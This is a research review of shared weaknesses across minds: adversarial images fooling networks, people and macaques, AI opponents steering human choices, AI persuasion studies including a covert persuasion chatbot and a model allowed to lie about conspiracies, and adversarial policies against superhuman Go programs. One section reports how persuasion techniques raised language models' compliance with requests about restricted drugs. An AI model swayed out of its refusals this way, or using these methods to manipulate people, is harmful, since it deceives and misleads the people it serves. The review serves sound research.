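Separate research has tested whether people can make sense of adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used published images that researchers had made only to fool machines. Many were nonsense patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob labelled as a bagel. In most of the eight experiments, people had to guess the machine's label, but in one they said what the picture was.

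Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, which was nearly always above 80. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the machine. The table shows both measures in percent.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
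|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74 | 50 |
| Nonsense patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91 | 62 | 50 |
| Nonsense patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| Nonsense patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90 | 10 | 2 |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81 | 29 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits: choose from nine | 89 | 16 | 11 |
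| Photographs altered in one corner: choose from two | 87 | 73 | 50 |
| Objects with altered surfaces: choose from two | 83 | 60 | 50 |

The third row shows how far apart the measures can be. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser expects one match. The 88 percent therefore includes everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. The chance of k matches by guessing is

P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

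which gives 37 percent for exactly one match and 26 percent for two or more. By this count, about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would "agree with the machine". The real participants did much better than that, but not one of the 335 in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half the images.

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own. In the first, people labelled each picture by choosing between the network's answer and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's answer 49.8 percent of the time. In another condition, the alternatives were also plausible. For a nonsense pattern containing a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano, they were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement across the pictures then fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The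 network had been more than 99 percent confident with all 999 alternatives available.

Replacing the patterns with others that the network had put in the same categories, but that people had rated as poor likenesses, also pushed agreement below chance. People did no better than guessing on any of the newly made images that looked like static. Even patterns that had fooled at least nine of ten networks produced agreement below chance when the rival labels were tempting.

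The two sets of results are compatible. People notice some of what the network responds to, such as a colour or a row of repeated rectangles, and this is enough to beat chance when the wrong labels are random. But it rarely leads them to the network's answer. Neither group measured how often people and the network would naturally agree, since random labels make the task easy and hand-picked alternatives make it hard.

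Even high agreement would not show that the images mislead people, because a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Zhou and Firestone make the same distinction. They suggest that a network would also label the blob as merely bagel-like if it had that option, but it has to pick a label. If they are right, the pattern reflects the network's limited choice of answers as much as a difference in perception.

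Zhou and Firestone also predicted, in what they call the "knowable noise" conjecture, that people will tend to see a resemblance to the attacker's chosen category if the attack is visible, robust and transferable, and its target recognises objects about as well as people do. They doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the panda photograph, partly because they thought the eye couldn't register such small changes. The later finding that changes of 2 levels can bias a forced choice suggests that the eye registers more than they supposed.

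### Attacks fitted to a monkey's brain

An attacker who can record from a brain has more information to use. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques. They trained a simple classifier on the neurons' activity, and it identified whether the monkey was looking at a human face or a monkey face with about 98 percent accuracy. The researchers then altered images of human faces and counted an alteration as successful if the classifier labeled the neurons' response "monkey face".

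Attacks built on a group of ordinary networks were essentially ineffective on both the neurons and people who saw the pictures for 1.5 seconds, even when the changes were easy to see. Attacks built on a network that the researchers had fitted to the recorded neurons succeeded on up to 19 percent of the faces. An image-translation program trained to turn human faces into monkey faces reached 21 percent, but its changes still succeeded 16 percent of the time when flipped, so much of their effect didn't depend on how they fitted the face. No other type of flipped or degraded picture succeeded more than about 4 percent of the time, which makes the 19 percent result more convincing.

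Going from monkey to human faces was easier, and just fading in a similar human face worked on 69 percent of pictures. Across the whole set, pictures that shifted the responses of the monkeys' neurons also tended to shift people's answers, about as consistently as differences between individuals allow. The networks' answers matched only weakly. People and macaques therefore appear to share more of these weaknesses with each other than either shares with ordinary networks.

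Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, achieved much finer control. They recorded how roughly ten sites in a macaque's visual cortex responded to photographs. Overnight they fitted a network to those responses and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed to the same monkey the next day. The changes were nearly invisible, but they could drive a chosen site far outside its usual range while mostly leaving its neighbours unaffected. One site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones.

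This experiment is closer to running the panda calculation on a brain than anything done with people, and it shows that primate vision can be very sensitive to small, well-chosen changes. But the researchers fitted the attack to one animal's neurons, so the result is not evidence that an exploit transfers. They also measured how the neurons fired, not what the monkey saw or chose.

Gaziv and colleagues' model also predicted that, on average, one fixed pattern could not push the neurons in a chosen direction whatever the photograph. Such universal patterns do work on image classifiers, so if the prediction is right, this is an important difference between classifiers and primate vision. The researchers did not test the prediction on the animals. The experiments that biased people's choices didn't test it either, because they tailored each pattern to its own photograph.

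### Images from robust networks

By far the largest effects on people come from attacks on networks that are hard to fool. Adversarial training makes a network robust by attacking it throughout training and teaching it to keep the right label. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), 119 people saw altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. Attacks on an ordinary network hardly affected their answers. Attacks of the same size on a robust network of the same design led them to choose a category other than the original in about 90 percent of answers. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for guessing.

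The effect changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a very short glimpse. It also doesn't come from copying bits of the target animal into the picture, because people's answers didn't change when the experimenters blended in a real photograph of the target up to the same limit.

A likely reason is that a robust network has learned to ignore the faint patterns that ordinary attacks exploit. To fool it, an attacker has to change features that people use too. Making a network harder to fool can therefore make its remaining weaknesses more like ours.

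It is less clear that these viewers were wrong. The limit in this study was an ℓ₂ norm of 30, on a scale where each of the 150,528 values in a picture runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that allows a change per value of

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

which is 11 times the panda's 0.007. That is still far less than the typical distance between two photographs, about 130. But if a small, clever change draws a recognisable bird over a dog, a viewer who reports a bird has described part of what is there. Gaziv and colleagues counted any departure from the original label as an error, and they did not test whether people would return to that label with unlimited time.

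Robust networks also make many errors that people don't share. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures on which two of four robust networks would confidently disagree, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". An image generator produced the pictures, so they contained object-like shapes instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, until each of the 1,008 pictures had ten answers.

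Each network matched people's choices 49 to 51 percent of the time on the pictures built to target it. The four rates had to average 50 percent, because anyone who agreed with one network in a pair disagreed with the other. But the networks could have differed from each other, and none did better than the rest, even though people largely agreed among themselves. The majority answer among the other viewers matched an individual's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time.

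A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people on 67.3 percent of answers, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3 percent. So robust networks share some but not all of our category boundaries. A search aimed at one network finds errors specific to that network, much as Nakkiran's attacks worked on a single network and almost no other.

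Individual people may also have weaknesses of this kind that others don't share. Reznik and colleagues note that these would be hard to discover, because experimenters can't easily target one person's visual system. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) took a first step by generating ambiguous pictures at the boundaries between a network's categories and adjusting networks to predict individual viewers' answers. Adjusting the networks to the whole group's answers improved accuracy by about 4 percent, and adjusting them to one person added about 2 percent more. The study then made pictures intended to steer particular people. The small gain from adjusting to individuals suggests that much of what can be predicted about these judgements is common to the group, though a better model of each person might reveal more individual differences.

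### How large is the effect?

The table compares people with networks that the attackers had not used to build the images.

| Images | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs seen for about 70 milliseconds (Elsayed and colleagues) | Error rate 4 to 9 points above the flipped control | Attack succeeds on 57 to 89 percent of images |
| Pairs of photographs, changes of at most 2 levels, no time limit (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 52 percent of choices follow the attack | 85.3 percent of choices follow the attack |
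| Photographs altered using a robust network (Gaziv and colleagues) | About 90 percent of answers leave the original category | Similar rate with about half as much change |

The second row gives the cleanest comparison, because people and the network faced the same two-way choice. But 52 and 85.3 percent look closer together than they are, since guessing alone gives 50. Suppose that on each trial a chooser either follows the attack or tosses a coin. If the chooser follows the attack on a share q of trials, the measured rate is q + (1 − q)/2, so

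q = 2 · rate − 1

That gives 4 percent for people and 71 percent for the network. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which would make the human figure too low, but inattention could hardly explain a gap this large.

Ordinary attacks that change a network's answer only weakly bias people's judgements. The pattern tips a judgement that was nearly balanced, but people go by the plain content of the picture whenever it bears on the question. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak bias could still matter if someone applied it to very large numbers of people. They suggest that an attack might make something look more trustworthy. But they tested only whether pictures looked more like cats, trucks and other ordinary things, so it is unknown whether such patterns can affect trust.

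Images made using robust networks do change how most viewers label them. But with these images it is also hardest to tell whether the viewer is mistaken or the original label no longer fits.

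## Do people share weaknesses in choice and persuasion?

People also make mistakes when they choose between options and when they listen to arguments. An attacker can't run the panda calculation on a brain to cause such mistakes, but can run a similar one on a network that imitates people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tried this with three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020).

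### An opponent trained on imitation people

The method has three steps.

1. Record the choices that people make in an ordinary version of the game. Train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and their results.
2. Train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first. It plays against the imitation over and over, and training strengthens whatever moves lead the imitation to make the choices that the experimenters want.
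3. Set the adversary against new people. The imitation network tracks each person's choices during the game, and the adversary uses this record to pick its next move.

In the first game, a person chooses between two squares a hundred times. After each choice, a smiley face shows that the person has won a cent, and a sad face shows that they have won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary secretly decides whether each square will pay. Its goal is to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It can't just make the target pay more often, because each square must be assigned exactly 25 rewards.

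The imitation network, which had learned from 484 people in an earlier study, chose the target 76.4 percent of the time against the adversary. The 157 new people chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent without steering.

The adversary could do this because people see only the result of the square they pick. Here is a made-up example with seven choices.

| Trial | Target pays? | Other square pays? | Person picks | Person sees |
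|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | target | smile |
| 2 | yes | no | target | smile |
| 3 | no | yes | target | sad face |
| 4 | no | yes | target | sad face |
| 5 | no | no | other | sad face |
| 6 | yes | no | target | smile |
| 7 | no | yes | target | sad face |

Each square gives three rewards, but the person finds all of the target's and none of the other square's. The target's first two rewards establish a habit. The adversary then uses up the other square's rewards while the person is choosing the target, and when the person tries the other square, it makes the target give another reward. In simulations, the trained adversary used all of these tactics and also spaced out the target's rewards once the habit had formed, saving some for later.

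In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 shapes, and it got no information about how any particular person was doing. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people tend to make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people wouldn't expect them. The result needs some caution because the difference is only about two errors in 350 trials and the two groups took part at different times.

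The third game tests trust. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units of money and can send some to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much of the tripled sum to return. The adversary played the partner. When researchers trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. A second version, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap, so the same method can also steer people towards a fairer result.

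### What carries over to new people

In the first game, the adversary had never played against the people it was tested on, but about three-quarters of its effect on the imitation network transferred to them (20 points above an even split, compared with 26.4 for the network). Because the network was trained to imitate people, this is poor evidence that networks and people develop the same weakness independently. It is better evidence that people share a weakness with each other, because the network learned from one group and the attack worked on another.

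People share a vulnerability to a strategy here, since the adversary adjusted its rewards to each player. The strategy also suits a particular kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. They then tested each adversary on the opponent the other had been trained against. The table gives the percentage of simulated choices that went to the target.

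| Adversary trained to steer | Tried on imitation Q-learners | Tried on imitation people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8 | 58.1 |
| People | 55.2 | 76.4 |

Both kinds of learner are easy to steer, but most of the effect disappears when an adversary built for one kind is used on the other. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), who proposed the game in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had found the same pattern with reward schedules fixed in advance. In simulation, the best schedule for a Q-learner led it to choose the target 64 percent of the time. A schedule built for a different model of the chooser reached 53 percent, less than the 55 percent from a schedule designed by intuition.

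An open competition later tested many ways of steering people in this game, with 3,521 participants. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning method in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It needed no trained network and relied on their guess that people like regularity. While a person keeps choosing the target square, the method gives rewards in an easily noticed rhythm with slowly lengthening gaps. If the person tries the other square, the rhythm stops until the person commits to the target again. People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues.

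Some competitors used a fixed schedule, which gives everyone the same rewards in the same order whatever they choose. The best fixed schedule scored roughly 65 percent, only about 5 points behind the winner. Because a fixed schedule is a single input, this result is the closest the choice experiments come to one exploit that works on many people.

Even so, an average doesn't show that a schedule works on everyone. An average of 70 percent could mean that everyone chose the target 70 percent of the time, or that 40 percent of people always chose it and the rest chose it half the time. In the competition, responses to the winning method varied widely, with some people sticking closely to the target and others showing hardly any preference.

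### Were the choices mistakes?

An exploit has to lead to a wrong choice, so it matters whether preferring the target is a mistake. By the players' own standard of winning as much as possible, a strong preference was a small mistake. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that people who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while those with a stronger preference won 24.6. Someone who tossed a coin each time would expect to win 25 of the 50 available rewards, and no adversary could steer that person.

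Favouring the target square was a reasonable error, because the algorithm had hidden rewards in the other square, which therefore rewarded people less often when they tried it. They erred partly because nothing they could see showed that the squares were equal, and partly because they explored too little. The more they favoured the target, the easier it became to hide rewards in the other square. The key-pressing game has a clearer standard for error, since its rules define which shapes call for a response, but it also shows the smallest effect.

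The stakes were tiny. Dezfouli and colleagues paid each participant 40 cents, plus a cent for each smiley face or each unit of money won in the trust game. A strong preference in the competition cost about three cents. Participants therefore had little reason to look for a hidden pattern, and they had nothing to reason about except the squares' record of payments. These experiments show that people share habits of quick trial-and-error learning that an opponent can exploit, but they don't show whether the same people would be as easy to steer with their savings at stake, or with time to take advice.

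### Different people move in the same direction

Arguments give people more to think about, but they also make exploits harder to identify. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Most experiments measure only how much opinions change, which could result from either persuasion or manipulation.

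*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) uses a series of randomised experiments to argue that political arguments change the views of both American parties' supporters roughly in parallel. It argues that the common belief that such arguments persuade people who already half agree and make opponents dig in is mostly wrong. In one experiment, described in a 2019 draft of the book, about 1,000 Americans recruited online and a separate group of policy professionals rated the idea of a flat income tax from 1 to 7. Some of them first read a newspaper article by a Republican senator in favour of the tax, and the others didn't.

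Among people who hadn't read the article, Republicans liked the flat tax more than Democrats did, by over a point in the online group and about two and a half points among the professionals. Reading the article moved both parties in both groups towards the flat tax by half a point to a point, so they still disagreed about as much as before. Coppock found the same pattern across age, education, race and sex. Effects are usually small, around 5 percentage points for an article or a video advertisement, and fall to between a third and a half of their original size within ten days.

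Coppock admits that the strong form of the thesis, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false. The draft defends a weaker form, that arguments don't move one group towards a position and another away from it. Both forms concern averages. An experimenter can't observe the same person both with and without the article, and can only compare one set of people with another. If a group's average moves by 5 points, every member may have moved by 5, or a tenth of them may have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move. The article can therefore have the same average effect on two groups even if it failed to persuade most people in both.

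Parallel movement also doesn't show that an argument exploits a weakness. Good reasons should have the same effect. Let H be a claim and E a new piece of evidence. The rule for updating probabilities says

log( P(H | E) / P(not H | E) ) = log( P(H) / P(not H) ) + log( P(E | H) / P(E | not H) )

The first term on the right is what a person believed beforehand, which varies between people. The second is the strength of the evidence, which is the same for everyone who agrees on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 20 percent chance should move to 33 percent, and someone who gave it 50 percent should move to 67 percent. They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction by a similar amount, and neither has made a mistake. Opinions on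 tax also depend on values, so the formula only partly explains how they change, but it shows that responding similarly to an argument isn't evidence of a shared flaw.

### True claims and false ones

Experiments on false beliefs come closer to showing an exploit, because beliefs can be checked against the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The experimenters allowed the model to lie and told it to argue either for or against the theory. Average belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it. One of these changes must have been away from the truth, whether the theory was true or false.

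Truth had some advantages. Arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguments in favour. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy. Much of its persuasive power must therefore have come from false or misleading claims. Participants could not easily check these claims during the conversation, so their mistake may have come as much from missing information as from poor reasoning.

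In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied what makes an argument effective. Over four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first three, the persuader argued for a British policy, and the other person rated it from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7.

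The AI's advantage came largely from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims.

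Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The third would be a candidate for a shared exploit, because someone could then persuade people just as well by piling up weak or false arguments. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study does show that how much people change their minds is a poor guide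 to whether what they heard was true, but it doesn't show that they ended up with worse opinions, because the policies have no agreed right answer.

The AI also did not persuade everyone. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various human persuaders. The AI's average lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but that does not mean it moved every member of those subgroups. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

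Who people think they are talking to can also affect how easily they are persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the experimenters told some participants that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. The model had the same instructions in both cases, so the difference can't come from giving it a better case to argue in one of them. Participants tended to see an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it, and this made them less critical of what it told them.

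### Eight weeks of hidden argument

These studies paid people to sit through an argument, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in something closer to everyday use. For four weeks before the experiment began, 3,160 people used a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation allowed it. Two other groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

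The table shows how far each method moved people in the direction it argued for. The second column gives the change in standard deviations, which measure it relative to the spread of opinion. The third shows how many more people in a hundred took the chatbot's side on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

| Method | Change on the opinion scale | Change on the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point |
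| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points |

The 1-point figure has an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7, so the true value may be zero. The covert group also had less exposure than one might expect over eight weeks. Forty percent of its members never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and members averaged only two or three such conversations.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only those people, its average effect on them was

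0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This doubles the effect, but it is still only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the finding that persuasion depends on the amount of argument.

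The covert group was also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. The covert method, though more manipulative, worked much less well than the open one, which gave people a case they could consider and reject. But Velez and colleagues restrained the covert chatbot to avoid suspicion, so the comparison doesn't show how well a bolder one would work.

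### What does personal tailoring add?

If people differ in which arguments move them, a message written for one person should work better than a message written for everyone. Earlier research on microtargeting, which matches political messages to personal characteristics, suggests that this advantage is modest, according to Velez and colleagues. In one experiment they cite, both randomly chosen and carefully selected messages moved opinion on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted an opinion about immigration.

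Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. A review, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), found that the differences between alternative versions of a message are small and vary a great deal from case to case. They remain unpredictable even when researchers account for the conditions that are supposed to matter, so it is hard to know in advance which version will suit whom.

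In the competition with the two squares, the fixed schedule moved people's choices about 15 points from an even split, and the winning method, which responded to each person's choices, moved them about 20. By this rough measure, adapting to the person added at most a third to the fixed schedule's effect, and some of that gain may be due to the clever use of patterns.

A long message may make tailoring unnecessary. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of changing a given listener's mind. By the same arithmetic as for repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance that at least one claim succeeds is 46 percent with 12 claims and 85 percent with 37. The 37-claim message could then persuade most of an audience even if no single claim persuaded more than one listener in twenty. Because different claims might persuade different people, a message can have broad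 appeal without exploiting a single weakness that its audience shares.

### The same techniques on language models

Psychologists have identified techniques that often sway people, such as appeals to authority or shared identity, praise, and getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tried seven of them on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. They asked the model to insult the user or to help make restricted drugs, both of which its training discourages. It complied with 33 percent of the control requests and 72 percent of those that used one of the techniques.

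Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that reason before they answer. This time all the requests concerned drugs. The persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent across 126,000 conversations. The average effect was positive for all 21 combinations of model and technique, and statistically significant for 19. Asking for something smaller first had one of the largest effects and praise one of the smallest, but the results depended heavily on the exact wording.

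The researchers chose drugs for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. The 16-point rise therefore applies to borderline cases, which are the easiest to sway, much as a faint pattern can decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. They also didn't test the same messages on people. The result shows that one family of techniques works on both people and models, but not that they share an exploit.

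Some of these techniques also resemble good reasons to comply. A request from an expert is more likely to have a legitimate purpose, so giving it more weight can be sensible. That rule works well among people who can verify each other's credentials, but it is easy to abuse in a text conversation, where anyone can claim to be an expert and the model often can't check.

Meincke and colleagues think the models most likely learned these responses from human writing, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. Later training on human ratings may have strengthened the tendency by rewarding polite and cooperative replies. This is plausible, and it would explain why three companies' models respond alike. But neither study varied the training text, and some of the effects could have a simpler cause. A language model tends to continue the pattern of a conversation,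 so after granting one request it may grant a similar one without having learned anything about how people honour commitments. Researchers could test these explanations by training two otherwise identical models, one of them on text without such exchanges.

If this weakness comes from human writing, the models inherited it from people, much as Vicuna may have inherited some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. People and chatbots would then not be independent evidence that different minds fall for the same tricks, and a mind that learned from something else might not fall for them.

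## Does superhuman skill remove a shared weakness?

The strongest programs for the board game Go play far better than any human, and they learn mainly by playing against themselves, not by imitating people. Many of them still share a weakness that amateur players easily avoid, so limited ability and copying people are not the only reasons minds share weaknesses.

Go also provides a clear standard of error, because its rules settle who has won.

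### How a Go program works

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when these experiments began, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search explores the more likely moves and replies, adding one position at a time and using the network to evaluate it. Each added position is one search step, or "visit", and more steps generally make the program stronger.

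KataGo trains by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search chose. A better network then improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

### An opponent that amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not access the network's parameters. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

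The first adversary exploited a scoring rule. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when passing ended the game in a loss for KataGo. The researchers blocked this by forbidding early passes and trained another adversary, which found the cyclic attack. This attack involves a cyclic group, which is a group of stones that forms a closed loop.

1. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a loop.
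2. The adversary gradually surrounds the loop from the outside. In one game that the researchers analysed, this took more than a hundred moves.
3. The adversary fills the loop's remaining liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has many chances to save the loop, often just by capturing the small group inside it. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the loop.

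The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move. By Wang and colleagues' estimate, 128 steps are enough for superhuman play. Game theorists measure how badly a strategy π can lose by its exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max_π′ u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average score of an opponent π′ against π, and v is the opponent's average score if both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each side plays black half the time, v is 0.5. Nobody can find the best possible opponent in a game as large as Go, but any adversary gives a lower bound. This adversary gives a bound of 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5.

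The adversary is poor at Go in general. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs.

### From KataGo to other programs

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs from other developers. These rates are low and, with so few wins, imprecise. They are still surprising, because the adversary loses to amateurs and even the best professionals almost never beat such programs.

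The low rates may underestimate how much the programs have in common. The adversary chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would do, so its predictions were often wrong against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A person who understands the strategy can adjust to the opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone.

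Pelrine used the same strategy to beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was using 100,000 search steps. Other players have beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt with it. These wins show that all five programs have the weakness, but not how often the strategy succeeds, because nobody recorded every failed attempt. Players must adapt the strategy to each game, as people did in the experiment with two squares. A fixed sequence of moves might not work against even two of the programs.

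### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08 percent of training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo using only 32 search steps. But after more training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against that version when it used 4,096 steps.

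Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training the program and training the adversary for nine rounds, and the other used a different type of network. The table shows how often new adversaries won.

| Program | Attack | Search steps | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 |
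| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 4,096 | 75 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, smaller inner group | 4,096 | 59 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, smaller inner group | 65,536 | 42 |
| Program with a new type of network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78 |

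In the gift attack, a new kind of exploit, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The adversary then rescues a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the success rate had fallen from 91 percent to zero for the gift attack at 512 steps, and from 65 to 3 percent for the cyclic attack at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary, which found a version of the cyclic attack with a larger loop. The adversary beat the May program in 56 percent of games at 65,536 steps, after using 9 percent as much computing power in total as KataGo.

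The nine rounds of training produced a similar result. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and nearly always beat the earlier ones too. But the adversary trained against the final version won 42 percent of games at 65,536 steps. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games at 512 steps, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

All nine adversaries attacked loops, which differed slightly in size, position, and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. Training KataGo on some of these shapes did not reliably protect it from others.

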